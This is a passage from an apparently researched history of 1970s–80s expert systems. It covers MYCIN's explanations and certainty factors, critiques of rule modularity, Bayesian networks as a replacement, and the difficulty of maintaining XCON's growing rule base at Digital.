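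Clancey wrote a small program to show what better explanations might look like. It related each of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to a general story in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. Its explanation for the rule linking alcoholism to *Diplococcus* meningitis was that alcoholics may inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which carries organisms into the lungs, and that their resistance is low. The reader still had to know that *Diplococcus* commonly lives in the mouth and throat and can travel from the lungs through the blood.

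### Strategy hidden in the order of the clauses

RULE535, which Clancey calls the alcoholic rule, has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, there is evidence for *Diplococcus* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

The order of these conditions mattered in MYCIN, though it makes no difference in logic, because backward chaining pursued them one at a time. The first three conditions ensure that the program establishes what sort of infection it is dealing with before it considers particular bacteria. The fourth keeps MYCIN from asking whether a child drinks, and it rests on a social assumption unrelated to bacteria. Only the fifth is the evidence that the rule is about. If someone had moved it to the top, MYCIN might have asked about drinking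 before it had established whether the patient had meningitis.

Clancey recovered a diagnostic plan by listing the order in which MYCIN settled its goals. The program first established whether there was an infection, then whether it was in the blood, the bladder or the membranes around the brain. Next it evaluated the cultures and identified any organisms in them. For meningitis, it determined whether the disease was bacterial before deciding which bacteria to cover. Working from the general to the specific is sensible, and a teacher would want to explain it to a student. But no rule stated the plan. The rule writers had built it into the order of the clauses, and Clancey had to draw diagrams of the rule base to find it.

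When several rules bore on the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which depended only on when someone had entered them. It considered alcoholism before steroids because rule 535 comes before rule 543. A student would have found no medical reason for this order. Readers of the printed rules had no way to know that the order of rules never reflected a physician's strategy, although the order of clauses within a rule often did.

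People sometimes asked the builders why they did not publish the rules, since physicians and students could not use the program. They replied in *Major Lessons from This Work* that publishing them would not be useful. The rules mixed the key evidence with conditions that only set the context, left out many causes, and followed a diagnostic strategy they never stated. They were "not readable as text, nor were they intended to be", and made more sense when the program used them than when read alone.

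This is a large concession from a group that had written in 1975 that a display of the rules "should be comprehensible", though the two statements conflict less than they seem to. A physician who typed WHY saw one rule at a time, applied to a patient they knew, whereas someone reading a printout of 450 rules has no patient in mind and doesn't know which rules are used together. The 1975 claim is plausible for the physician, but it gives little support to the idea that people can understand a system by reading its knowledge base.

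### NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN

NEOMYCIN was Clancey's attempt to put the missing knowledge into the program. He developed it with Reed Letsinger and drew on long discussions with a physician, Tim Beckett. By the end of 1980 they had a version that separated the medical associations in MYCIN's rules from the classification of diseases and from the strategy for reaching a diagnosis. Metarules, which are rules about how to use other rules, expressed the strategy without medical terms. One was "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them". When the hypothesis was bacterial meningitis, the program looked up which causes were classified as unusual, found *Listeria* and a group of gram-negative bacteria, and investigated those. It asked whether the patient was a compromised host before it asked about white blood cells. MYCIN might have used the same order, but NEOMYCIN could show a student the principle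 behind it, which was to prefer broad questions.

Clancey reports that unravelling MYCIN's rules required many hours with the people who had written them, and warns that the method may turn an expert into "a taxonomist of his or her own knowledge". Some strategy also remained implicit in the order of NEOMYCIN's metarules, because the program did not always include the reasons for that order.

Looking back in 1993, Clancey also noted that spelling out the reasons for a rule can make a program less robust. Suppose the builders replace the principle of asking general questions first with the exact conditions that justify it, such as the physician being in a hurry and the specific finding being rare. The program will then not apply the principle when it lacks information about those conditions.

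William Swartout took a different approach with XPLAIN, which he built around the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Tufts that adjusted doses of the heart drug digitalis. According to Swartout, earlier programs explained themselves either by displaying prewritten, or "canned", text or by translating their own code into English. Canned text can give reasons, but it may become false when a programmer changes the code. Translated code stays accurate but includes only the reasons that the programmer put into it, which was also MYCIN's limitation.

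XPLAIN avoided this choice by generating the advice program. Its builder supplied a model of causes and effects, along with general principles for turning such facts into a procedure. An automatic programmer then derived the working program and recorded each step. The resulting program lowered the digitalis dose for patients with high blood calcium. XPLAIN could explain that calcium and digitalis both make the heart muscle more excitable, and that too much excitability can cause a fatal disturbance of its rhythm. A physician given only the dosing rule would have had to know these facts already to understand the reason for it.

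XPLAIN required someone to formalize the medical theory and the design principles in enough detail for a machine to write the program from them, which is much harder than writing down a rule of thumb. A mistake in the theory would appear in both the program and its justification, so the two would be consistent but wrong. XPLAIN's successor, the Explainable Expert System, separated out more kinds of knowledge, including the definitions of terms. Later work in that project also let users ask follow-up questions when an explanation had not helped them.

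There is little evidence that any of this improved people's understanding. *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction* describes NEOMYCIN as still being prepared for students, and Clancey defends its design in his 1993 retrospective without reporting a test of whether anyone learned more from the program. The case for XPLAIN and the Explainable Expert System rested mainly on examples of the explanations they could produce. These examples show that a program can supply reasons that MYCIN could not, but not that readers understood the programs better or found more of their errors. The MYCIN group's survey of physicians recorded only that they wanted explanations.

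### What a reader gets from a faithful trace

MYCIN's explanations were valuable because they accurately described what the program had done. A physician could trace a surprising conclusion to the rule or typed answer responsible for it, and a specialist could then correct the rule. Clancey ended his critique by crediting the rules with making it possible, because writing medical knowledge down explicitly allows people to examine and improve it. Reading the rules let him find what they left out, but this took him years, even with the people who had written them available to answer questions.

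The trace did not show why a rule held, so it could not help anyone decide when to make an exception. It also did not distinguish evidence from conditions that only controlled the order of questions. In the terms used earlier, MYCIN was inspectable, and people who already knew the medicine and the inference engine could comprehend a good part of it, but students needed more than the rules to do so.

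By 1993 Clancey had concluded that whether a system is a "glass box" depends on how its design relates to what a community of users knows and does, not on the system alone. He wrote that if he had seen this in 1975, he would have tried something simpler before building GUIDON. He would have given medical students the original MYCIN, with cases that showed what it could do, and challenged them to find patients in the clinic for whom it failed and to explain why.

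## Why MYCIN's rules were not independent of one another

In 1975, MYCIN's builders claimed that its rules were independent of one another, which was true of the rules' wording but not of their certainty factors. How much a finding should change a physician's mind often depends on what the physician already knows, but a MYCIN rule uses the same certainty factor whenever it fires.

### How MYCIN added up evidence

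For evidence E that favors a hypothesis H, Shortliffe and Buchanan originally defined the certainty factor, MYCIN's measure of a change in belief, as:

> CF(H,E) = (p(H|E) − p(H)) / (1 − p(H))

In this formula, p(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and p(H|E) is its probability afterwards. The denominator is the initial doubt about the hypothesis, so the certainty factor is the share of that doubt which the evidence removes. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, pointed out that a program using certainty factors can therefore rank a less likely hypothesis above a more likely one. A hypothesis that rises from 0.8 to 0.9 has a certainty factor of 0.5, while one that rises from 0.2 to 0.8 has a certainty factor of 0.75 and is ranked first, although it is less likely.

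The physicians who wrote MYCIN's rules estimated how much more strongly they would believe the conclusion once they knew the evidence, rather than working from the formula. Some of their numbers also reflected the danger of missing an organism. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the builders' 1984 book, gives the example of *Pseudomonas* in burned patients. The physicians gave it extra weight in their rules because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics.

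When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive certainty factors x and y, MYCIN combined them as x + y(1 − x), so the second rule removed a fraction y of the doubt the first one left. MYCIN acted on the total only if it exceeded 0.2. Its builders chose this cut-off to spare the user questions that could make little difference, and to keep the program from recommending treatment for almost every disease, since a sick patient shows a little evidence for most of them.

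The cut-off made the effect of a weak rule depend on its neighbors. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that three rules each support streptococcus with a certainty factor of 0.1:

| Rules that fire | Calculation | Total | Does MYCIN consider streptococcus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1 | 0.1 | No |
| Two | 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.19 | No |
| Three | 0.19 + 0.1 × 0.81 | 0.271 | Yes |

The third rule is no stronger than the other two, but adding it could change the patient's treatment. Deleting any one of the three would change it back. There is nothing wrong with letting weak evidence accumulate, but someone who reads a single rule at 0.1 cannot predict its effect without knowing which other rules support the same conclusion.

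MYCIN's conclusions depended as much on the formula that combined its rules as on the rules themselves. Until about 1977, MYCIN kept separate totals for and against each conclusion and subtracted one from the other. Eight or nine favorable rules might bring the total in favor to 0.999, but a single unfavorable rule at 0.8 would reduce the result to 0.199, just under the cut-off. This sometimes led MYCIN to wrong conclusions. Van Melle changed the formula for mixed evidence to (x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|)), where x and y are the positive and negative values being combined. The new formula gives 0.99 or more in the same case, so the same rules now led to a different conclusion.

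### The dispute of 1976

In late February 1976 the MYCIN group began a week-long argument by email about how to choose certainty factors. Victor Yu was writing the meningitis rules, many of which had very small certainty factors, such as 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15. He wanted minor clinical signs to add up until they justified treatment. According to a summary by Carli Scott, one of the programmers, Yu had adjusted the numbers on various rules until he found a scale that worked with the combining formula and the cut-off. He then kept to that scale, and if the program got a case wrong, he looked for missing information to add rather than change the existing numbers.

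Clancey objected that adjusting small numbers to improve the program's performance violated the principle that each rule was an independent piece of knowledge. Jan Aikins, another member of the group, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without damaging Yu's system. Yu answered that the doctor would find the meningitis rules easier to work with because they came with a definite scale. He thought a newcomer would probably cause the older rules for blood infections to malfunction. Yu considered it easy to add a rule to MYCIN, but thought the hard part came afterwards, when the program started to recommend the wrong therapy.

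Clancey then wrote a memo with an example about whether to carry an umbrella. It has three rules:

1. If the forecast gives a 20% chance of rain, expect rain (0.1).
2. If it is summer, expect rain (−0.9).
3. If there are many clouds, expect rain (0.1).

Each number seemed reasonable to Clancey by itself. When all three rules fired, the formula then in use gave 0.19 − 0.9 = −0.71, a strong prediction of dry weather. Clancey's own judgment was 0.5 in favor of rain. Clouds and a 20% forecast are weak evidence of rain in winter, when they are common, but much stronger evidence in summer, when they are unusual. Van Melle's later formula would have given a slightly worse answer, −0.88.

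In the memo, Clancey admits he had long assumed that "because a rule looks like a discrete object it is necessarily modular". He notes that Shortliffe's thesis had already set out the necessary precautions. Rule writers were supposed to put dependent pieces of evidence into one rule and screen each new rule for improper interactions with the existing ones. Clancey suspects that most of the group had not fully appreciated this.

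*Major Lessons from This Work* describes the dispute as one over two ways of writing rules. In the first, the specialist sets a rule's number from experience, without looking at other rules, and trusts that numbers set too high will roughly balance those set too low. In the second, the specialist looks up rules with similar evidence or similar conclusions and sets the new number relative to theirs. The second way seems safer, but using it means giving up the idea that rules can be written independently.

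### Two kinds of modularity

In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (1986), David Heckerman and Eric Horvitz of Stanford's medical computing group distinguished two properties that earlier writers had treated as one. Rules have *syntactic modularity* if someone can add or remove one without rewriting the others, and *semantic modularity* if adding or removing one doesn't affect whether the others are valid. MYCIN's rules were syntactically modular by design, but Heckerman and Horvitz argued that uncertain rules are rarely semantically modular.

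They wrote the certainty factor with a third term, CF(H,E,e), where e is whatever else is known when the new evidence E arrives. Semantic modularity then requires that

> CF(H,E,e) = CF(H,E)

for every e that might be known. MYCIN assumed this without stating it, because each rule had a single number that took no account of e.

The likelihood ratio, λ, helps show what the condition requires. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 1986) starts from the properties that the builders wanted certainty factors to have, such as not depending on the order of the evidence. Any number with these properties must rise and fall with λ. For favorable evidence, one suitable conversion from λ to a certainty factor is CF = 1 − 1/λ.

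This conversion yields MYCIN's combining formula. Suppose two findings have certainty factors x and y, so that 1/λ is 1 − x for the first and 1 − y for the second. If the findings are suitably independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the combined 1/λ is (1 − x)(1 − y). The combined certainty factor is therefore 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which equals x + y(1 − x).

Two findings are *conditionally independent* if knowing about one tells you nothing about the other, both among patients who have the disease and among patients who do not. Heckerman and Horvitz report that semantic modularity holds if and only if the evidence meets both conditions. Medical findings often fail them. High fever and a high white cell count both reflect how severe an infection is, so patients with one are more likely to have the other. If one rule for each finding gives the disease a certainty factor of 0.4, MYCIN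 combines them into 0.64, even if the second finding adds almost nothing to the first.

Adams had reached a similar conclusion ten years earlier, under a slightly stronger assumption of independence. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 1 in 11 and one finding supports it with a strength of 0.7. That finding raises the probability to 8 in 11. A second, independent finding can then multiply the probability by at most 11/8, because a probability cannot exceed 1. This limits the second finding's strength to about 0.04. A specialist who assigned it 0.3 would have unknowingly contradicted the first rule.

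### The urns and the burglar alarm

Heckerman and Horvitz used an example with three urns to show how easily modularity breaks down. Urn 1 contains equal numbers of white and black balls, urn 2 contains only white balls, and urn 3 contains only black balls. Someone receives one of the urns at random and draws balls from it without looking inside, replacing each ball before drawing the next. How strongly does drawing a black ball support the hypothesis that this is urn 1?

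If the first ball drawn is black, it does not change the probability that the urn is urn 1. The chance of drawing black from urn 1 is 1/2. If the urn is not urn 1, it is equally likely to be urn 2, where black is impossible, or urn 3, where black is certain, so the chance is again 1/2. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 and the certainty factor is 0.

Now suppose the person drew a white ball first, which rules out urn 3. A black ball on the second draw then rules out urn 2, so the urn must be urn 1 and the certainty factor is 1. The rule "if the ball is black, then it is urn 1" therefore needs a certainty factor of 0 in one situation and 1 in the other, the two ends of the range for favorable evidence.

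Replacing the balls makes the draws independent once the urn is known. The difficulty is that "not urn 1" covers two very different urns. Each draw changes which of them is more likely, and therefore how to interpret the next draw. The same happens whenever there are three or more competing hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and more than one piece of evidence bears on them. MYCIN had to identify an organism from a list of 120.

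The second example, which Heckerman and Horvitz took from Kim and Pearl, concerns rules that lead from one finding to several explanations. A neighbor calls Mr. Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. Holmes remembers that an earthquake set it off last time, and on the way home he hears a radio report of an earthquake 200 miles away. The alarm had been strong evidence of a burglary, but the earthquake now explains it, so a burglary is much less likely. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, but once the alarm has rung, evidence for one makes the other less likely.

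In a second paper, *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987), Heckerman and Horvitz showed that rules can still represent this story if almost every combination of observations has its own rule. For example, a phone call supports burglary at 0.8 without a radio report, but at only 0.1 with one. The story needs seven such rules. If the broadcast were garbled and Mr. Holmes had to piece it together from clues, the number of rules would grow exponentially with the number of clues. Each rule would be readable, but a reader would have trouble finding in them the simple fact that either a burglar or an earthquake can set off the alarm.

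### Did it matter in practice?

MYCIN's builders reasonably replied that the program worked. In 1979, Clancey and Greg Cooper had tested how much its advice depended on the exact certainty factors. They reran the ten meningitis cases from the blinded evaluation after rounding every rule's certainty factor to a coarser scale. MYCIN's original scale ran from 0 to 1,000 in whole numbers. With five intervals, the only values left were 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With two, they were 0, 0.5 and 1.

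| Intervals on the scale | Cases with a different list of organisms (of 10) | Cases with different treatment (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Treatment did not change in any case until the scale for rule strength was reduced to four intervals. Even with two, MYCIN prescribed the same drugs for seven patients out of ten. The builders concluded that specialists needed only four or five degrees of strength, and that a rule's number could be off by 0.2 without much harm. They suggested that this was because chains of rules were short, a single rule settled most conclusions, and one drug often covers many organisms, so an error in the list of organisms need not cause an error in the prescription.

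The result answers part of the worry about Yu's rules. On the five-interval scale, a rule at 0.05 rounds to 0 and no longer counts, and the ten patients would still have received the same drugs. The result is a weaker answer to Heckerman and Horvitz. Rounding moves some numbers up and others down, so many of the errors should cancel, whereas counting the same evidence twice always pushes the total in the same direction. The experiment also kept the same rules throughout and ran them on cases that MYCIN already handled well. A test of semantic modularity would have added and removed rules, preferably rules written by an outsider such as Aikins's doctor in Boston, and checked whether the numbers on the existing rules were still right.

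The builders also defended overlapping rules because, if several lines of reasoning lead to the right conclusion, the program can still reach it when one rule is wrong or one laboratory result is missing. This is sensible engineering, but *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that it makes the problem of dependence worse. When all the overlapping evidence was present, the program had no safeguard against counting the same information several times. The remedies were to look for overlapping rules, group related findings into one rule, arrange general and specific rules in a hierarchy, and choose each rule's number with related rules in mind. All four require whoever writes a rule to know about the other rules.

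Adams accepted that MYCIN performed well despite the theoretical objections, probably because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. He warned that the same method might do badly in other fields.

An experiment with Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases, comes closer to measuring the harm done by wrongly assuming independence. In *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, Heckerman (1988) gave three methods the same observations and the same probabilities from a specialist, so the methods differed only in how they combined them. The first, called simple Bayes, assumes findings are independent among patients with any given disease. The second also assumes they are independent among patients without it, the assumption that fails for the urns. Heckerman describes this method as closely related to MYCIN's formula. The specialist rated the results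 for 24 difficult cases from 0 to 10, without being told which method had produced which.

Simple Bayes averaged 8.52 and the method resembling MYCIN's averaged 7.33. The specialist noticed the difference, but it would not have affected the patients, because both methods chose the best available diagnosis in 17 of the 24 cases and scored identically when Heckerman weighted each error by the harm it would do. This supports the builders' view that a faulty treatment of uncertainty can still lead to good decisions. But the test covered one field and relied on one specialist, who had also supplied the program's knowledge, and Pathfinder's developers had already merged the most obviously dependent findings.

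The third method scored 0.03. It applied x + y(1 − x) to the probability of a disease given each finding, so it treated absolute beliefs as changes in belief. MYCIN may have contained some of the same confusion. Horvitz and Heckerman (1986) report in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence Research* that MYCIN's specialists had supplied absolute beliefs. But the comparison is unfair to MYCIN in one important way, because MYCIN could count evidence against a disease and the third method could not. Heckerman suspected that this limitation was the main reason the third method did so badly.

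### Bayesian networks

Heckerman and Horvitz proposed replacing uncertain rules with influence diagrams or the closely related Bayesian networks, which they also called belief networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain, such as whether the alarm rang. An arrow from one node to another means the probability of the second may depend on the first. Each node has a table of probabilities, with one entry for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

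In Mr. Holmes's network, arrows run from "burglary" and "earthquake" to "alarm", and from "alarm" to "phone call". The table for the alarm gives its probability with neither cause, with only a burglary, with only an earthquake, and with both. When the radio reports an earthquake, the probability of a burglary falls according to ordinary probability theory, so nobody has to write a special rule for it.

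Missing arrows also represent assumptions. The lack of an arrow from "burglary" to "phone call" means that a burglary is assumed to affect the call only by setting off the alarm. A reader who suspects that the neighbor is the burglar can see this assumption and dispute it. MYCIN also relied on independence assumptions throughout its knowledge base, but they were in the combining formula, where a physician reading the rules would not have found them.

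Networks also keep a weaker kind of modularity. Suppose Mr. Holmes remembers that it is April 1 and that he played a trick on his neighbor last year. The expert adds a node for April Fools' Day with an arrow to "phone call" and revises the table for the call. The tables for the alarm, the burglary and the earthquake stay as they were. The expert has to decide which arrows the new node needs, and may get this wrong, but the diagram then shows which probabilities to review.

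A belief network requires someone to supply many probabilities. A node's table doubles in size with each additional yes-or-no cause, so a symptom with ten possible causes would need 1,024 probabilities. Kim and Pearl had a method for calculating many of these from each cause's separate effect, which helps when the causes combine in a simple way. Even simple Bayes, which leaves out dependencies between findings, needs a probability for every finding under every disease. Pathfinder covered 51 diseases and more than 130 kinds of findings, which comes to over 6,600 probabilities. MYCIN's builders had chosen one number per rule partly because they could not get specialists to provide more. Heckerman and Horvitz answered that rules representing the same dependencies would usually take at least as much effort.

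Shortliffe, who had helped create certainty factors, also came to favor belief networks. In 1992 he and Heckerman wrote in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that these networks overcome many of the older model's limitations and offer a promising way to build practical expert systems.

Heckerman and Horvitz accepted rules that hold with certainty. If two lines are parallel, they do not intersect, and no further fact about the lines will change that. Such a rule remains true when someone adds or removes other rules, unless a new rule contradicts it outright. They suggested that the if-then format may have come from this kind of reasoning, and that researchers still expected rules to be modular when they began attaching numbers to them. Rules without numbers avoid this particular problem, although rules that take actions can still interfere with one another, as XCON's did.

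## How XCON's growing rule base became hard to change

XCON's rules had no certainty factors, but they could interfere with one another because they all worked on the same memory, and one rule's action could determine which rule fired next.

### Configuring a VAX

Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose their computers' parts, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. An order for a VAX-11/780, the first machine XCON handled, typically had about 90 components, chosen from around 420. Before a factory could build the system, employees called technical editors had to check by hand that nothing was missing and decide where every board, box and cable would go. Digital had tried several times to write a conventional program for the job and had failed each time.

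John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon started work on XCON, which his papers call R1, in December 1978. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) gives many examples of the constraints XCON had to respect. A master tape drive could control up to seven other tape drives, and an order with more drives than its masters could control needed an extra part to turn one of the others into a master. An order with more than three bus adaptors, the units that connect groups of devices to the processor, needed another cabinet. XCON produced a set of diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine.

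For its forward chaining, XCON kept descriptions of the parts ordered and of partial configurations, such as a board assigned to a slot, in a working memory. The rules, written in a language called OPS4, ran in a repeating cycle:

1. **Match.** The interpreter compares every rule with working memory and lists the rules whose conditions hold, along with the items that satisfy them.
2. **Conflict resolution.** It picks one entry from the list.
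3. **Act.** It carries out that rule's actions, which usually add, change or delete items in working memory.

An average order took 1,056 cycles and about two and a half minutes of computer time.

McDermott divided the job into small subtasks called contexts, such as assigning power supplies or choosing cables. Each context had about eight rules on average, and a rule could fire only while its context was active. Even so, several rules matched on almost every cycle. Often it did not matter which one fired, but when it did, XCON relied heavily on a strategy of preferring the more specific rule, meaning one that matched all the items another rule matched and at least one more.

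Two rules from the power supply context show the strategy at work. In shortened form:

- Rule 2: If a module is in the cabinet, there is space for its power supply and a supply is available, install the supply.
- Rule 7: If a unibus adaptor is in the cabinet, there is space for its power supply, and both a supply and an H7101 regulator are available, install the supply and the regulator.

A unibus adaptor is a kind of module, so rules 2 and 7 both match when the cabinet contains one and the parts are available. Rule 7 fires because it also matches the regulator. Rule 2 doesn't mention this exception, so someone who read only that rule would wrongly expect XCON to install the supply alone for a unibus adaptor.

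### How a correct new rule can upset the old ones

An invented example, much simpler than the real rules, shows how such effects can spread. An order contains a controller, a memory board and two power supplies. The program has two rules:

- Rule A: If a module has no power supply and one is available, give it that supply.
- Rule B: If a module has no power supply and none is available, add one to the order.

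An expert then points out that controllers need two supplies each, so a programmer adds a third rule:

- Rule C: If a controller has no power supply and two are available, give it both.

Rule C is correct, but what happens next depends on which module the program deals with first.

| Cycle | Rules A and B only | C added, controller first | C added, memory board first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: controller gets one supply | C: controller gets both supplies | A: memory board gets one supply |
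| 2 | A: memory board gets the other | B: program adds a supply to the order | A: controller gets the other |
| 3 | None | A: memory board gets the new supply | None |
| Result | Controller lacks power | Correct | Controller lacks power |

When the controller comes first, rule B fires on an order where it never fired before, although nobody has edited rule B, and when the memory board comes first, the new rule does not fire. The special-case strategy does not prevent this. It ranks C above A for the controller, but A also matches the memory board, which C does not use. Neither that match nor C's is a special case of the other, so some other strategy determines which fires first.

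The programmer could fix this by adding a condition to rule A, so that no other module gets a supply while a controller is waiting. XCON had conditions like this. One of its rules assigned a single-port disk drive to a channel only if no dual-port drives remained unassigned, because dual-port drives should come first on the channel. The rule did not include that reason, much as MYCIN's rules omitted the reasons for the order of their clauses.

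This ordering mattered because XCON almost never undid a step. McDermott had found that, with enough knowledge, the program could choose an acceptable step every time. The main exception was fitting boards into the unibus boxes, where it sometimes had to try several arrangements. Anyone who added a rule had to make sure the program still had enough information at each step to choose correctly. XCON's rules were therefore syntactically modular but not always semantically modular, even though they involved no probabilities.

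McDermott tried to measure how closely the rules were connected by counting how many different rules could fire immediately before or after a given one. He called finding the exact averages "more or less impossible" because it would require tracing the effects of every order a customer might place. In 20 sample orders, about two different rules fired immediately before each rule, and about two immediately after. The contexts limited the true averages to at most ten before and eight after. *R1* (McDermott, 1980), a shorter paper with the same title, gives both averages as 3, which the longer report had only assumed.

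Even the program's author could not say exactly which rules might follow which. But because the rules were grouped into contexts, someone changing a rule usually had only a handful of others to study. McDermott reported that harmful side effects were rare and usually stayed within the changed rule's context.

### From 250 rules to 6,200

XCON's demonstration version of April 1979 had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. Over the next five months, experts examined its output for more complex orders and pointed out mistakes. McDermott would find the rule responsible and often copy it and add a condition to the copy, which he called "rule splitting". By September the program had about 750 rules. McDermott wrote in *The Formative Years* (1981) that XCON needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task.

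Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an article based on a 1983 talk by a member of Digital's AI staff, reports a later figure of 2,500 rules. KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history without a named author, takes its numbers from a 1984 retrospective by McDermott and Judith Bachant of Digital. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the largest figure and reports that about half of the rules changed every year.

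| Date | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | About 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | About 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, original version | 772 | McDermott |
| June 1980, rewritten version | About 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | About 850 | McDermott |
| 1982 | About 2,000 | KubeDojo |
| 1983 or 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| November 1983 | About 3,300 | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

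The table has two entries for June 1980 because McDermott's group was rewriting the program in OPS5, a newer version of the language. Polit's figure is lower than the November 1983 figure, perhaps because it dates from the talk earlier that year.

The number of rules is a poor measure of how much knowledge about computers the program contained. Only 480 of the 772 rules contained knowledge about configuration. The rest handled tasks such as counting parts and printing results. Another 84 rules only closed a context when nothing was left to do in it, and McDermott admitted that a single general rule could replace them all. The rewritten version was a third smaller than its predecessor but could do slightly more.

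### Accuracy and savings

In October and November 1979, six experts checked XCON's work on 50 orders, spending eight hours on the first and about an hour on most of the others. They found 12 mistakes. Ten of these involved finer details than human configurers normally worked out. Over the following months, XCON configured over 300 more orders, and the experts rejected only nine of the configurations.

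Its record then got much worse. Digital began using the program in all its American assembly plants during 1980 and gave the staff there a form for reporting problems. From May to December they filled in a form for about 40% of orders. McDermott divides the causes into five roughly equal groups:

- wrong descriptions of components in the database
- wrong rules
- missing rules
- errors in the order as someone had typed it in
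- misunderstandings by the person reporting the problem

If the groups were exactly equal, wrong or missing rules affected about 16% of orders. Many people at Digital were disturbed because they had expected XCON to get at least 90% of orders right by then. McDermott's explanation was that XCON had processed only a tiny fraction of the orders customers could place. His analysis of the 20 sample orders supports this, because almost a third of the rules never fired on any of them. Correct results on those orders were therefore no evidence that the unused rules were right.

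XCON was useful despite this error rate because people checked its work. The technical editor for VAX-11/780 systems became the program's "supervisor" and examined its diagrams before passing them to the technicians. An expert can fairly easily notice a misplaced board on a diagram, and correcting it before assembly takes little work. In the terms used earlier, XCON was reasonably safe well before it was reliable. The people reporting problems were also judging the program's output, so they could see that something was wrong without reading its rules.

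Some problems arose even though the rules were correct. In July 1980 a plant manager complained that XCON added missing parts to incomplete orders, which was one of the main things McDermott had built it to do. About 20% of orders were incomplete. The plants preferred to assemble what they could and ask the customer about the rest, so they had no use for a diagram that included the missing parts. A reviewer could have checked every rule against Digital's manuals without discovering this problem.

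Popular accounts give more impressive figures for XCON's later performance. Middlesex University's teaching notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, credit it with 80,000 orders by 1986, an accuracy of 95–98% and savings of $25 million a year, but cite no source. The accuracy figure is close to the results of early 1980, when experts accepted about 97% of the configurations, but far from those of the following eight months. It also means little without a definition of an error. If XCON got 89 components right and one cable wrong, the percentage would depend heavily on whether that counted as a failure. It is also unclear whether the savings are net of maintenance, which Polit thought was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

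The evidence that XCON was valuable is stronger than the evidence for any particular dollar figure. Digital used it regularly from January 1980. According to Polit, it came to configure orders for all VAX-11 systems made in the United States and was an integral part of manufacturing. Digital also set up a group to maintain it, with 12 people planned for the first year, and later paid for a new version. Digital is unlikely to have done this for a program that did not help it.

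### What made changes difficult

By 1987 XCON's performance was satisfactory, as Soloway and colleagues put it, but the program was becoming harder to change. Digital's programmers were changing about 3,100 of its 6,200 rules each year, or 60 a week.

McDermott had noticed part of the problem when XCON was about an eighth of that size. He thought a program like this had to grow bit by bit, because experts could say what was missing only when they saw the program make a mistake. But he found that adding knowledge this way was likely to produce a "convoluted" knowledge base that was harder for people to understand. His group's rules contained repetition, sets of rules that one general rule could replace, and roundabout ways of doing simple things. The rewrite in OPS5 took several people a total of about four months' work, longer than he had expected. It removed about 150 rules through simplification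 or generalization. He predicted that XCON would need at least one more rewrite.

The programming language also made XCON's rules hard to change. The English versions in articles are free translations. McDermott wrote that an OPS4 rule "looks only remotely like its English equivalent", and that people who did not know the language needed a human translator. OPS5 was easier to read, but new maintainers still needed about three months to become proficient in it. A Digital engineer who wanted to check an XCON rule usually had to go through a programmer, whereas MYCIN could print its rules in English for a physician.

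Digital also had trouble finding people to maintain XCON. Polit recalls that most members of the first maintenance group were engineers with no expertise in AI, and that they needed about a year and a great deal of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. The company responded with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship in building expert systems. Training people for this long, mainly to keep existing systems running, does not fit well with the early hope that a specialist could simply add rules.

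Some major changes did go smoothly. To satisfy the plants, the programmers made XCON configure each incomplete order a second time, leaving out any component that depended on a missing part. This took about 50 new rules and less than a month of one person's work. About 100 more rules let customers who were buying many nearly identical systems impose their own constraints. When a customer's constraint applied, these rules changed working memory to satisfy it, and then the ordinary rules continued. McDermott reports that both additions required "virtually no change to the rules already there".

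The shared memory that allowed rules to interfere with one another also made these extensions possible. A programmer could change what an old rule did without editing it, by adding new rules that changed the data it would find. This made features easier to add, but the next maintainer could no longer understand the old rule without knowing that the new ones existed.

### RIME

To make the system easier to change, Digital began writing XCON's successor in a new rule language called RIME, short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit". The original program had left much of its structure implicit. McDermott had distinguished three jobs that rules did: extending the configuration, controlling the order of decisions, and looking up or calculating information. All the rules had the same if-then format, so a maintainer had to work out which job each one did. Each context was a bare name with no description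 of what the subtask was for. A rule's exceptions were in other rules, which took priority only because of how the interpreter resolved conflicts. RIME was meant to make programmers state more of this structure, including the part each rule played in solving the problem.

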